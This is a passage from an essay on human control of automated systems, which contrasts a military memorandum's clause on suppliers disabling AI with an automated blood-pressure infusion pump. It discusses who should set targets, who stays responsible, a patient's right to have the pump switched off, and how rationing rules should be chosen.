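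The clause about disabling AI concerns both reliability and control. An AI system that its supplier can switch off in the middle of a battle is less reliable in a broad sense. But the clause also settles who may stop the machine, and it would do so even if the supplier always had good reasons for stopping it. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure, and separately defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A perfectly reliable system could still need correction if people changed their minds about what it should do.

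### Does a perfect infusion pump need a nurse?

Few of these reasons support asking a nurse to confirm each dose from a pump that never makes a mistake. The nurse would have no errors to catch and might introduce some. The argument that only a moral agent may decide to kill also doesn't apply to an ordinary change of dose, because a pump, unlike a weapon, is meant to help the person it acts on.

Firlej and Taeihagh found a similar contrast in American policy. The military's directive calls for human judgment over weapons, while guidance from the Department of Transportation dropped the assumption that an automated vehicle needs a human driver. A passenger who accepts a ride benefits from the vehicle's reliability, whereas a more reliable weapon may make an enemy soldier more likely to die.

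Responsibility still matters in the hospital, but it belongs mostly with people other than the nurse who confirms the doses. If a patient dies despite correct doses, the family may want someone to explain the treatment. The doctor who chose the target pressure can explain it much better than a nurse who pressed "confirm" 288 times a day. The hospital also needs someone who understands the pump and can answer for the decision to use it.

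Human control remains most important in choosing the target blood pressure. Drugs that raise blood pressure can reduce blood flow to the fingers and toes, and at high doses a patient may lose some of them. A pump can calculate the dose needed to reach a target, but that calculation doesn't account for how much risk this patient would accept to survive. A dying patient may want to stop treatment altogether. The patient, or someone who speaks for them, should then be able to have the pump switched off, even if it is giving exactly the right dose to reach its target.

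A drug shortage would make the pump more like the weapon. If the forty pumps on a ward had enough for only thirty patients, software that divided the supply would be deciding who might die. It could perfectly follow a rule such as saving as many lives as possible, but some people would prefer to give every patient an equal chance, and neither choice is a calculation error. The hospital should choose the rule beforehand, with people who can defend it to the patients who lose out. It could then let the pumps apply the rule without a nurse approving each dose.
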